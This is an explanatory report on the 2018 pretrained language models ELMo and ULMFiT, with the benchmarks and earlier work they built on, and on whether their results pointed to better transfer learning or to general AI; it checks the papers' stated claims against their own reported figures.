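# How the 2018 language-model pretraining results were read: better transfer learning or a path to general AI

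## Language models and pretraining before 2018

Natural language processing (NLP) is the research field that builds computer systems to handle human language, for uses such as translation, spam filtering and question answering. A language model predicts missing or following words in text, and engineers had long used such models in speech recognition and translation software. In 2018 four systems gave them a larger role: ULMFiT, by Jeremy Howard of the teaching organisation fast.ai and the doctoral student Sebastian Ruder; ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington; GPT, from the company OpenAI; and BERT, from Google. The developers of each system first trained a network to predict words in a large body of general text, a step called pretraining, and then reused it on particular tasks such as answering questions or judging the tone of a review. The four systems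 set new records on many of the field's standard tests.

People rarely disputed the 2018 scores, but they disagreed about what the scores meant. Most researchers saw an advance in transfer learning, which is using what a model learned on one task or dataset to do better on another. Many doubted that the tests measured understanding, and a few people suggested that larger versions of the same networks might lead to much broader abilities. Each interpretation depends on assumptions about how people built NLP systems before 2018 and what the tests required.

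### Building an NLP system in 2017

A team that wanted to sort film reviews into positive and negative typically began by downloading word vectors. A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word, and words with similar uses have similar vectors. The team replaced each word of a review with its vector and fed the vectors into a neural network. The network's other parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, started at random values, and the team trained them on thousands of labelled reviews. If the team then needed a question-answering system, it usually designed another network and trained it from scratch, reusing only the word vectors.

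Most of the vectors came from two methods, word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014). Young, Hazarika and colleagues (2017), in *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, describe two variants of word2vec: one predicts a word from its neighbours within a small window, and the other predicts the neighbours from the word. In the simplest case, with a single neighbour c, the model estimates the probability of a word w as

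p(w | c) = exp(t(w) · n(c)) / Σᵤ exp(t(u) · n(c))

Here n(c) is the neighbour's vector, t(w) is the candidate word's vector, and the sum runs over every word u in the vocabulary. Training raises the product t(w) · n(c) for words that occur together, so words that occur near the same neighbours end up with similar vectors. GloVe reaches a comparable result by counting how often words occur near each other and compressing the table of counts.

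Each word gets only one vector, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about cash and in a sentence about a river. Young and colleagues also point out that "good" and "bad" can end up with nearly identical vectors because they appear in similar contexts, which makes it harder to tell praise from complaint. A more basic limit is that the vectors fill only the first layer of the network, so the other layers still had to learn from scratch how words combine. In *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, a 2018 essay in The Gradient, Ruder put the vectors' usual benefit at two to three percentage points on tasks with little training data.

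Howard and Ruder (2018) wrote in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* that this practice required large labelled datasets and days of training for each model. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) wrote in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that efforts to build general-purpose representations for language understanding had met "only very limited success", and that nearly all the successes involved training data that closely resembled the test data.

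### Predicting the next word

Ruder's essay illustrates next-word prediction with the words "The service was poor, but the food was". A good model assigns a high probability to "delicious" as the next word and a low one to "slow" or "Tuesday". To do this, it must have learned which adjectives describe food and that "but" signals a contrast with "poor". Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the word that actually came next more likely. Because the next word is already in the text, nobody has to label the data. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

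In 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which process text one item at a time. At each step the network combines the new word with its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the text so far, and uses the updated state to compute the next-word probabilities. Simple recurrent networks tend to lose information over long stretches of text. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which dates from 1997, adds gates, learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much old information to keep, how much new input to admit and how much to pass on. LSTMs were still hard to train on long documents. In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) found that training on whole film reviews quickly broke down when they enlarged the hidden state or carried the training signal back over more words. LSTMs were also slow, because they could not start processing a word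 until they had finished the one before it.

The transformer, introduced by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed that bottleneck by dropping recurrence and relying on attention alone. For each word in a passage, the network weights every word by its relevance, then builds a new vector for that word from the weighted sum. In "the bank raised its rates", the new vector for "bank" can draw heavily on "rates". Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel with separate parameters, and a transformer stacks many layers. A weighted sum ignores word order, so the design has to add information about each word's position to the input, as *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani, 2018) explains. On English-to-German translation the transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations,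 more than two points above the previous best. The English-to-French version trained in 3.5 days on eight graphics processors, which Vaswani and colleagues called a small fraction of the computation used to train the best earlier models. GPT and BERT used transformers, while ELMo and ULMFiT still used LSTMs.

### The main benchmarks

Researchers compared systems on benchmarks, which are public datasets with fixed test items and a scoring rule. For reading comprehension they usually used the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*; Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), built from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid online workers wrote 107,785 questions and marked the answer to each in the text. A system receives a paragraph and a question and must pick out the part of the paragraph that answers it. For example, if the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the paragraph says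 that water vapour falls "under gravity", the answer is "gravity". The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that share words with the human one. On this measure people reached 86.8%, and the dataset's first baseline, a fairly simple statistical classifier, reached 51.0%. The task is narrower than "reading comprehension" suggests, because the answer always appears word for word in the paragraph.

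Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, created the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) by showing workers a photo caption without the photo and asking them to write one sentence for each of these three relations. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field," the instructions gave the examples that there are animals outdoors (follows), that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral) and that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradicts). The corpus has 570,152 sentence pairs, enough to train neural networks, but the workers' writing habits left accidental patterns, called dataset artifacts, that later let models predict many labels without using the caption.

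The captions in SNLI describe simple visible scenes, and by 2017 the best systems were within a few points of human accuracy on it. Williams and colleagues therefore built MultiNLI, with 433,000 pairs from ten genres that include fiction, government reports and telephone calls. Only five genres appear in the training data, and the test has a "matched" half from those genres and a "mismatched" half from the other five. ESIM, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 86.7% on SNLI and about 72% on each half of MultiNLI. The same design trained only on MultiNLI reached 60.7% on SNLI, nominally the same task, so much of what it had learned was specific to its training data.

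*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) addressed this narrowness by combining nine existing English datasets into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, with a public ranking of models by average score.

| GLUE task | What the system must decide | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | 67,000 |
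| MRPC | whether two news sentences mean the same | 3,700 |
| QQP | whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| STS-B | how similar two sentences are, from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
| MNLI | the MultiNLI inference task | 393,000 |
| QNLI | whether a Wikipedia sentence contains the answer to a question | 105,000 |
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 |
| WNLI | whether a sentence still follows after a noun replaces its pronoun | 634 |

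Wang and colleagues deliberately included small datasets in GLUE, expecting that these would eventually make it uncompetitive to train a separate model for each task with no outside knowledge. GLUE thus favoured transfer by design, and a high average on it is good evidence that transfer works across its nine tasks. It is weaker evidence about language in general, since every task takes one or two sentences as input and requires only a label or a number as output.

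### Forerunners, 2015 to 2017

Pretraining a whole network on raw text was already a few years old. Dai and Le tried it with an ordinary language model and with a sequence autoencoder, a network that compresses a text into a single vector and then reproduces the text from it. They copied the resulting parameters into a classifier and fine-tuned it, which means they continued training it on labelled examples. On the IMDB film reviews, an LSTM with random starting values misclassified 13.50% of the test set, and one that started with word2vec vectors misclassified 10.00%. Starting from the language model reduced the error to 7.64% (the figure in the paper's results table, though its text gives 8.98%), and starting from the autoencoder reduced it to 7.24%, slightly better than the previous best of 7.42%.

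Their results on shorter texts were mixed. On single sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, pretraining with a language model gave a slightly higher error than no pretraining, 21.7% against 20.3%. The autoencoder helped only after they trained it on more unlabelled text, 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, which lowered its error to 16.7%. Howard and Ruder later objected that the method needed millions of documents from the same domain as the task, which few users have.

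In April 2017, OpenAI's *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described an LSTM trained for a month on four graphics processors to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. A simple classifier trained on the frozen network's 4,096 hidden values reached 91.8% accuracy on a standard set of film-review sentences, where the previous best result, from a combination of 30 models, was 90.2%. One of the hidden values tracked sentiment so closely that a threshold on it alone classified 92.30% of IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 together. The network had been trained without sentiment labels. It presumably came to track sentiment because this helped it predict what an angry or a pleased customer would write next.

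On 598,000 reviews from the business-review site Yelp, the "sentiment neuron" model's accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labelled examples grew ten-thousandfold. Its final accuracy of 95.22% was below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that counted short word sequences. The model also did badly on a task about image descriptions. Radford and colleagues called the Yelp plateau a "capacity ceiling" and proposed training a better and larger model on a wider mix of text.

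A third approach reused a translation system. McCann, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Learned in Translation*, trained an LSTM to translate English into German, then kept the half that reads English and attached its outputs, called context vectors (CoVe), to the usual word vectors. A word's CoVe vector depends on the sentence, so "bank" can have different vectors for its two meanings. On SQuAD's validation questions, F1 was 65.4 with random word vectors, 76.0 with GloVe and 79.5 with GloVe plus CoVe. The gains over GloVe on other tasks were often small, such as from 87.7% to 87.9% accuracy on SNLI. The approach set new records on SNLI and on five-way sentiment classification, by 0.1 and 0.6 points. SQuAD F1 rose from 76.5 to 79.5 as the translation training set grew from 30,000 sentence pairs to 7 million. But the network for each task still started from random values, with CoVe as a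 richer input.

These projects were exceptions. In a revised version of *Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016), Ramachandran, Liu and Le counted Dai and Le's work and the sentiment neuron "amongst the rare studies" in which pretraining on unlabelled data had improved a supervised system. By the end of 2017 there was good evidence that pretraining could help on particular tasks, but no evidence that a single pretrained language model could help on most tasks.

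### Three claims of rising strength

Most of what people wrote about pretrained language models contains one or more of three claims, which are easy to confuse and are illustrated here with invented quotations. The reuse claim is that a pretrained model is a better starting point for language tasks: "Start your question-answering system from our network and you will need far fewer labelled examples." The scale claim adds that more computing power, data or parameters in pretraining will keep improving results: "We expect these scores to go on rising as we train bigger networks on more text." The general-capability claim is that scaling up pretraining leads toward broad or human-level ability: "Keep enlarging these networks and they will in time do most of the intellectual work that people do."

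A reader could accept the reuse claim but expect the gains to run out after one or two larger models, or accept the scale claim but expect improvement only on language tests. Dai and Le made the reuse claim. OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) went a step further and made a hedged scale claim about sentiment analysis and similar tasks, that more scaling "may further improve representation fidelity". When Wang and colleagues call for "general NLU systems" (NLU is natural language understanding), they mean systems that work across many language tasks, which is far short of general intelligence.

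What people wrote in 2018 shows what they were prepared to say before anyone knew how the larger models would turn out. Their later recollections may reveal expectations they never published, but hindsight can make a vague hunch seem like a prediction. The 2018 documents are biased too, since a cautious author leaves speculation out of a paper that reviewers will judge. Dates also need checking, because some sources were revised after they first appeared. The survey by Young and colleagues was first published in 2017 but has a passage on ELMo, because its authors kept updating it. TWIML's *Milestones in Neural Natural Language Processing with Sebastian Ruder* (2018), a podcast episode from October 29, is useful contemporary evidence. Its summary lists pretrained language models as one recent milestone alongside multi-task learning, then goes on to attention and memory-based networks. But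 the page gives Ruder's employer as Aylien in one place and DeepMind in another, so someone has probably edited it since.

### Timeline, January 2018 to February 2019

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | Howard and Ruder post the ULMFiT paper |
| February 2018 | The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington post the ELMo paper |
| March 2018 | Researchers report that a classifier can label about two-thirds of SNLI pairs from the second sentence alone |
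| April 2018 | Wang and colleagues post the GLUE benchmark |
| June 2018 | ELMo wins a best-paper award at NAACL, a leading NLP conference; OpenAI releases GPT |
| July 2018 | The Gradient publishes Ruder's essay on an "ImageNet moment" for NLP |
| October 2018 | Google researchers post the BERT paper |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, a much larger successor to GPT, and at first withholds the full model |

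## ELMo: a pretrained model as a part for existing systems

ELMo (Embeddings from Language Models) improved one part of the systems teams were building in 2017. Teams still designed a separate network for each task and trained it on labelled examples, but the network now received vectors from a large pretrained language model alongside the usual word vectors. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) tested this on six tasks in *Deep contextualized word representations* and set a new record on each.

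ELMo's closest forerunner was CoVe, which McCann and colleagues had to train on translated sentence pairs. A language model needs only ordinary text in one language, so Peters and colleagues could train theirs on about 30 million sentences.

### From text to vectors

ELMo's language model consists of two LSTM models that run in opposite directions. The forward model reads a sentence from left to right and predicts each next word, while the backward model reads from right to left and predicts each preceding word. For a sentence of N words, t₁ to t_N, training maximizes the sum

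Σₖ [ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) + log p(tₖ | tₖ₊₁, …, t_N) ]

The first term is the forward model's log-probability for word k given the words before it, and the second is the backward model's log-probability for the same word given the words after it. The two directions have their own LSTM parameters but share the first stage of the network, which turns words into vectors, and the last, which turns final states into probabilities.

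A word enters the network as a string of characters. Learned filters respond to short runs of letters, so even a word that never occurred in the training text gets a vector. That vector then passes through two LSTM layers in each direction. The result is three vectors for each word k:

- h(k,0) comes from the word's characters alone and is the same in every sentence.
- h(k,1) joins the forward and backward states of the first LSTM layer.
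- h(k,2) joins the forward and backward states of the second.

The outputs of ELMo's last two layers depend on the whole sentence. Peters and colleagues trained the network for ten passes over the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, a standard corpus for comparing language models. They froze the network's parameters before training a system for a particular task, so the task's labels could not change them.

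They then ran the frozen network over the task's sentences, recorded the three vectors for each word and mixed them into one:

ELMo(k) = γ · [ s₀·h(k,0) + s₁·h(k,1) + s₂·h(k,2) ]

The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ are positive and sum to 1, and each task learns its own set. Each task also learns a number γ, which scales the whole vector to suit the network that receives it. When the team used the top layer alone and left out γ, the SNLI system scored well below its baseline, and training failed completely on another task.

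Finally, the team joined ELMo(k) to the ordinary vector for word k and fed the longer vector into the existing task network. Adding a second ELMo vector at the output of the network's recurrent layer improved results further on SQuAD and SNLI. The team left the rest of the system unchanged.

For example, the nearest neighbours of "play" in GloVe include "playing", "game", "players" and "football", a mix of nouns and verbs mostly related to sport. Peters and colleagues instead took "play" in a particular sentence and searched other sentences for the occurrence with the most similar ELMo-style vector. For a sentence about a baseball fielder's spectacular play, they found one praising a ballplayer's all-round play. For a sentence about an actress who signed to do a Broadway play, they found one about actors with good roles in a successful play. A task network that receives these vectors doesn't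 have to learn from its own few thousand examples which meaning applies.

### Perplexity and a deliberately smaller model

The usual score for a language model is its perplexity, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σₖ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁) )

A model that gave every correct next word a probability of 1/40 would have a perplexity of 40, so lower is better. ELMo's network reached 39.7 on the 1 Billion Word Benchmark, averaged over its two directions. The best single model in a 2016 study by Józefowicz and colleagues, on which ELMo's design was based, had reached 30.0.

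Peters and colleagues deliberately accepted a worse perplexity. They halved all the embedding and hidden dimensions of the 2016 model, which cuts a typical weight matrix to a quarter of its size, to balance perplexity against "model size and computational requirements for downstream tasks". Anyone who used ELMo would have to run the network over every sentence of every dataset, so a slow model would have been a poor component. The paper reports no task results for the full-sized model, so it has no evidence on whether the lower perplexity would have improved those results.

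### Results on six tasks

Four of the six tasks have not come up earlier in this report. Semantic role labelling means working out who did what to whom in a sentence. Coreference resolution means grouping the expressions that refer to the same person or thing, such as a name and a later "she". Named entity recognition means finding the names of people, places and organizations. SST-5 involves rating the sentiment of a sentence from a film review on a five-step scale.

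| Task | Best earlier single model | Baseline without ELMo | Baseline with ELMo | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (question answering) | 84.4 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 24.9% |
| SNLI (inference) | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.7 | 5.8% |
| Semantic role labelling | 81.7 | 81.4 | 84.6 | 17.2% |
| Coreference resolution | 67.2 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 9.8% |
| Named entity recognition | 91.93 | 90.15 | 92.22 | 21% |
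| SST-5 (sentiment) | 53.7 | 51.4 | 54.7 | 6.8% |

SNLI and SST-5 use accuracy and the others use versions of F1. The last column divides the gain by the baseline's distance from 100. On SQuAD, for example, the baseline was 18.9 points below 100 and ELMo added 4.7 points, or 24.9% of that distance.

In the text, Peters and colleagues summarize these reductions as "6 - 20%", which understates the gains, since their own table shows reductions above 20% on both SQuAD and named entity recognition. The team had earlier submitted an anonymous draft, *Deep Contextualized Word Representations* (2018), to the machine-learning conference ICLR, with the same range in the text and a 22.2% reduction for SQuAD in the table. They later improved the SQuAD result but did not correct the range.

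ELMo's gains look smaller when measured against the best earlier systems, because some of the baselines were well behind those systems. On SNLI the margin over the previous best was 0.1 points, less than the standard deviation of 0.17 across five training runs. SNLI scores are also hard to interpret because of accidental patterns in the dataset. The margin on named entity recognition was about 0.3 points. The gains on semantic role labelling (2.9 points) and coreference (3.2) were much larger, and on both tasks a single model with ELMo also beat the best ensembles, which average the predictions of several models. The SST-5 result is the most direct test against CoVe, since the team put ELMo into nearly the same network that McCann and colleagues had used, and accuracy rose by one point.

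An ensemble of eleven ELMo systems scored 87.4 on SQuAD, slightly above the 86.8 that Rajpurkar and colleagues had measured for people. Peters and colleagues compared their result only with other systems on the public leaderboard.

The most practical finding was that ELMo reduced the amount of labelled data a system needed. With ELMo, a semantic role labeller trained on 1% of the examples did about as well as the baseline trained on 10%. Trained on all the examples, it passed the baseline's best score after 10 passes over the training set, while the baseline took 486 to reach that score. The comparison leaves out the computation used for pretraining, but Peters and colleagues had done that once and released the model for others to use.

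### What the layers contained

Earlier systems, including CoVe, had used only the top layer of a pretrained network. Peters and colleagues claimed that using all the layers was "crucial" and tested this on held-out development data. On SNLI the baseline scored 88.1, adding the top layer raised this to 89.1, and a learned mixture of all the layers reached 89.5. On semantic role labelling the scores, in the same order, were 81.6, 84.1 and 84.8. Most of the gain therefore came from having any context-dependent vector, and the mixture added a smaller amount.

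The evidence for SQuAD is inconsistent. In the table, using only the top layer raises F1 from 80.8 to 83.1, and using the full mixture raises it to 85.3, so the lower layers supply about half of the gain. In the accompanying text, the top layer alone adds 3.9 points and the other layers add only 0.5. Only the table's figures support calling the lower layers "crucial".

The team also examined what each layer had learned. To identify word senses, they averaged the vectors for each sense of a word in a hand-labelled corpus, then gave each new occurrence the sense with the nearest average. The second layer scored 69.0 and the first 67.4, compared with 70.1 for the best system built for the task and 65.9 for always choosing the first sense in the dictionary. The first layer did better on parts of speech, where a simple classifier got 97.3% using its vectors and 96.8% using the second layer's.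 Peters and colleagues concluded that lower layers capture more syntax and higher layers more meaning. Both tests fit that conclusion, but the differences are small, and both layers hold a good deal of each kind of information.

These tests are still the best evidence in the paper that the network had learned something about language in general from predicting the next word, since its training data had no labels for word senses or parts of speech. The CoVe network scored lower on both tests, although it had learned from human translations.

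### How frozen the model was

A team that uses a pretrained network as a fixed source of vectors can keep its existing system. When labelled examples are scarce, it can also train a small network on top of the large one without changing what the large one has learned. Dai and Le had instead fine-tuned the pretrained network, as Howard and Ruder did with ULMFiT.

ELMo's separation was not quite complete, however. In most of the experiments, Peters and colleagues first trained the language model for one more pass over the task's own text, ignoring the labels, and only then froze it. This greatly lowered the model's perplexity, from 72.1 to 16.8 on SNLI sentences and from 158.2 to 52.0 on SQuAD questions. SNLI accuracy on development data rose from 88.9% to 89.5%, a sizeable share of ELMo's total gain there, so some of that gain came from adapting the network to photo captions. Sentiment accuracy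 hardly changed, even though perplexity on those sentences fell from 131.5 to 78.6. The sentiment result suggests that one general network could serve without adaptation, and that lower perplexity does not always improve a classifier.

### What its developers claimed

Peters and colleagues presented ELMo as a better kind of word vector. Their introduction starts from word2vec and GloVe, and they stress that others can easily add ELMo to existing models. They expected "similar gains for many other NLP problems". By the standards of early 2018, results on six quite different tasks were strong support for this claim that ELMo could be widely reused.

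The ELMo team was more hesitant about the scale claim. They trained on a large corpus because their earlier work had suggested that this was important, but they then shrank the model. In the closing section of the *Deep Contextualized Word Representations* draft, they noted that language modelling gave them almost unlimited text and that they could immediately use any advance in it. They also cautioned that lowering perplexity further might not make the vectors more useful for other tasks, and that a different training objective might work better. The published paper omits this passage, perhaps because the team changed their minds or just needed the space. The passage makes no prediction, but it shows that in late 2017 the team did not assume that a better language model would be a better starting point for other tasks.

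The draft also has a sentence comparing the approach to computer vision, where researchers routinely reused networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection. That sentence, too, is missing from the published version, which came out a few months before Ruder based an essay on the same comparison.

Neither version contains the general-capability claim. Peters and colleagues call the network's representations "universal", but in context they mean useful across language tasks, and they use "language understanding" as a name for those tasks. They discuss no abilities outside language.

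### Reception

ACL Wiki's *Best paper awards*, hosted by the main professional association in NLP, lists the ELMo paper as the only winner for NAACL 2018. ArtsJournal's *Have Researchers Taught AI How To Recognize And Understand Language?*, an excerpt from a 2018 press report, describes ELMo as the most widely tested model so far and credits it with improving results "by as much as 25 percent". The figure matches the 24.9% cut in SQuAD errors, but a reader could easily mistake it for a 25-point rise in the score, which actually rose by 4.7 points. The excerpt also likens the reading test to SAT questions, although a SQuAD system only has to mark a stretch of the paragraph as the answer.

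Researchers mostly used ELMo as its developers had intended, by adding it to existing systems. One example is dependency parsing, the task of finding which word in a sentence each other word depends on. In *Deep Contextualized Word Embeddings in Transition-Based and Graph-Based Dependency Parsing*, Kulmizev, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2019) added ELMo vectors to the inputs of two established kinds of parser in 13 languages. One kind builds its analysis step by step, so an early mistake can lead to later ones, while the other searches for the best analysis of the whole sentence. The vectors helped the step-by-step parser more, because each word's vector carried information about the rest of the sentence, and the two became almost equally accurate.

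The ELMo models in that study came from another group, which had trained one for each of 44 languages on only 20 million words each, a small fraction of the original corpus. Kulmizev and colleagues also added BERT vectors to the same parsers in the same way, using a learned mixture of BERT's layers.

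## ULMFiT: transfer learning copied from computer vision

ELMo's developers trained a new network for each task and fed it vectors from a frozen language model. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder instead fine-tuned the language model itself and added only a small classifier on top. They copied the idea from computer vision, where an engineer who wanted to tell healthy crops from diseased ones could take a network trained on ImageNet and continue training it on pictures of crops. The first layers of a vision network detect general features such as edges, which help with almost any picture, while the last layers are specific to the original task.

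Howard and Ruder noted that vision researchers had tried the approach used by ELMo and CoVe but had almost entirely replaced it with fine-tuning, and they argued that NLP should do the same.

Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder posted the first version of their paper in January 2018 as *Fine-tuned Language Models for Text Classification* and called the method FitLaM. By May they had renamed it ULMFiT (Universal Language Model Fine-tuning), changed parts of the training recipe and added a sixth dataset. They published this version in July at ACL, a leading NLP conference.

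### The three stages

In the general pretraining stage, Howard and Ruder trained an LSTM to predict the next word in Wikitext-103, a collection of 28,595 Wikipedia articles with about 103 million words. They used an existing design, the AWD-LSTM, which has three layers with 1,150 hidden values each and carefully tuned dropout. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it memorizes less. This stage takes the most computation but has to happen only once, and they released the trained model for others to use.

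ULMFiT's second stage fine-tunes the language model by continuing next-word training on text from the target task, including any unlabelled documents. It does this because film reviews, for example, use different words and constructions from an encyclopedia.

ULMFiT turns the language model into a classifier by putting two new layers in place of the part that predicted the next word. Their input combines the LSTM's final hidden state with the maximum and the average of its hidden states across the document, because a few words anywhere in a long review may determine the label. Only these two layers start from random values. Training on the labelled examples then fine-tunes the whole network.

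Howard and Ruder ran the procedure twice, with one model reading forwards and one backwards, and averaged the two classifiers' predictions.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that store what the language model has learned. Changing them too fast erases that knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, while changing them too slowly prolongs training and lets the network start to memorize the labelled examples. Howard and Ruder saw forgetting with standard fine-tuning, which updates all the layers at once. On the IMDb film reviews, the error was lowest after the first pass through the data and then rose. With their full method, it held steady or kept falling until late in training.

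The recipe has three remedies. One is to give each layer its own learning rate, the number that sets how far each training step moves the parameters. For layer l, a step is

θ(l) ← θ(l) − η(l) · g(l), with η(l−1) = η(l) / 2.6

Here θ(l) stands for the layer's parameters, η(l) for its learning rate and g(l) for the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. If the top layer has a learning rate of 0.01, the next three layers down have rates of about 0.0038, 0.0015 and 0.0006. The same gradient therefore moves a parameter three layers below the top about one-eighteenth as far, which protects the general knowledge in the lower layers. Howard and Ruder found the factor of 2.6 by trial and error, after using about 3.3 in January.

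The second remedy, slanted triangular learning rates, varies the rate over time:

η(t) = η_max · (1 + 31p) / 32

The value p rises from 0 to 1 during the first tenth of training and falls back to 0 over the rest. With a maximum learning rate of 0.01 and 1,000 training steps, the rate rises from 0.0003 to 0.01 in the first 100 steps, then declines slowly over the remaining 900. The short rise quickly moves the parameters toward values that suit the new task, and the long decline refines them.

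The third remedy is gradual unfreezing, which applies only to the classifier stage. The first pass through the data updates only the last layer, and each later pass adds one more layer until the whole network is training.

Howard and Ruder tested the remedies on held-out parts of the training data for three of their datasets: IMDb, TREC-6 (short questions to be sorted by type) and AG (news stories to be sorted by topic). The table gives error rates in percent for models that read text in one direction only.

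| Classifier training | IMDb | TREC-6 | AG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network from random values | 9.93 | 13.36 | 6.81 |
| Pretrained, last layer only | 6.49 | 16.09 | 8.38 |
| Pretrained, all layers at once | 6.87 | 6.86 | 5.81 |
| Gradual unfreezing and slanted rates | 5.04 | 6.02 | 5.35 |
| All three remedies | 5.00 | 5.69 | 5.38 |

Training only the last layer of the pretrained model, a standard method in computer vision, did worse than training from scratch on two of the three datasets. On IMDb, the full ULMFiT method made about a quarter fewer errors than ordinary fine-tuning. Using a separate learning rate for each layer added little once the other two techniques were in place, except on TREC-6, a small dataset.

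### Results on six datasets

The datasets range from a few thousand labelled examples (TREC-6) to more than half a million (DBpedia and Yelp). The figures are test error rates in percent.

| Dataset | What the system must decide | Previous best | ULMFiT | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | whether a film review is positive or negative | 5.9 | 4.6 | 22% |
| TREC-6 | which of six types a question belongs to | 3.9 | 3.6 | 8% |
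| AG | which of four topics a news story covers | 6.57 | 5.01 | 24% |
| DBpedia | which of 14 categories an encyclopedia entry belongs to | 0.84 | 0.80 | 5% |
| Yelp-bi | whether a business review is positive or negative | 2.64 | 2.16 | 18% |
| Yelp-full | how many stars a reviewer gave, from 1 to 5 | 30.58 | 29.98 | 2% |

In the abstract of the published paper, Howard and Ruder report reducing error by 18–24% "on the majority of datasets". That was true in January, when they had five datasets and the figure held for three of them. After they added Yelp-full, it held for three of six, which is not a majority.

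The gain on TREC-6 is one or two questions in a test set of 500, and Howard and Ruder say it is not statistically significant. In January they had recommended that researchers stop using the dataset to evaluate classifiers. On IMDb, a single model had an error of 5.30%, and averaging the forward and backward models reduced it to 4.58%, so more than half of the improvement over the previous record came from using two models.

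Howard and Ruder also stress that they beat CoVe after pretraining on "more than two orders of magnitude less data" than its 7 million sentence pairs. They seem to have compared the number of Wikipedia articles with the number of sentence pairs. The articles average about 3,600 words, so the two collections probably held similar amounts of text.

### One hundred labelled examples

According to the abstract, ULMFiT with only 100 labelled examples matches training from scratch on 100 times more data. This holds for IMDb, but only when the second stage also uses 50,000 unlabelled film reviews. When that stage used only the 100 labelled reviews, ULMFiT matched training from scratch on 10 times as many. On AG the multiple was 20 without extra text and 50 with 100,000 unlabelled news stories. A company with an archive of unsorted customer emails easily has enough unlabelled text, but a team starting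 on a new kind of document may not.

The comparison also favours ULMFiT, because a neural network trained from scratch on a few hundred examples is a weak competitor. *Low-Shot Classification* (Usherwood and Smit, 2019) compared ULMFiT with naive Bayes and support vector machines, two much older methods that work from counts of words and phrases, on sorting Amazon reviews and tweets into negative, neutral and positive. With 100 labelled examples per class, ULMFiT classified 45.0% of the Amazon reviews correctly, against 49.1% for naive Bayes and 59.5% for BERT. With 1,000 per class, ULMFiT reached 56.6%, while both older methods reached about 61%. Usherwood and Smit deliberately gave ULMFiT no extra unlabelled text, so their study does not contradict the 100-fold result, but it suggests that ULMFiT's advantage with few labels depended heavily on that text.

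Howard and Ruder also tested the model without the Wikipedia stage. Leaving it out raised the error on TREC-6 from 5.69% to 10.67%, but on IMDb only from 5.00% to 5.63% and on AG from 5.38% to 5.52%. General pretraining made a large difference mainly when the task had little text of its own. On IMDb, a network that started from random values had an error of 9.93%, so most of the gain there apparently came from language modelling on the reviews themselves, which Dai and Le had already done in 2015.

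### What the 2018 paper claimed

Howard and Ruder called language modelling "a counterpart of ImageNet for NLP", the comparison on which Ruder based his July essay in The Gradient. They argued that text is available in nearly unlimited quantities for most subjects, and that a language model learns properties other tasks need, such as sentiment and the links between distant words.

Howard and Ruder described ULMFiT as a method that "can be applied to any NLP task", but they tested it only on text classification and acknowledged that inference and question answering "may require novel ways to pretrain and fine-tune". They called it "universal" because one recipe worked well on datasets of very different sizes and kinds. *Introducing state of the art text classification with universal language models* (2018), fast.ai's post for lay readers, also promised higher accuracy with less data.

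In the January paper, Howard and Ruder also wrote that better language models could improve results on later tasks, as better image models had in vision, and that more, and more varied, pretraining text should help too. As evidence, they compared the AWD-LSTM with a plain LSTM of the same size that lacked its dropout. The plain model's error was higher on all three datasets, for example 5.98% against 5.00% on IMDb. This supports the view that a better-trained language model gives a better classifier, but it doesn't test whether a larger one would. ELMo's developers had been more doubtful of that view. To make pretraining more scalable, Howard and Ruder proposed saving computation by having the model predict only the most frequent words. They did not suggest that larger language models would lead to broad or human-level ability.

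### Howard's account in 2025

In October 2025, a user called Al-Khwarizmi wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that "no one in the field expected modern LLMs" (large language models). Another user, jph00, disagreed, writing "It wasn't an accident." He said he had created ULMFiT because he thought that pretraining on a large general corpus and then fine-tuning was "the right way to go for creating generally capable NLP models".

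The writer was almost certainly Howard. In another comment in the thread, jph00 called ULMFiT "my paper with Sebastian Ruder", and the jph00 account on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, is in Howard's name and lists the paper among his publications.

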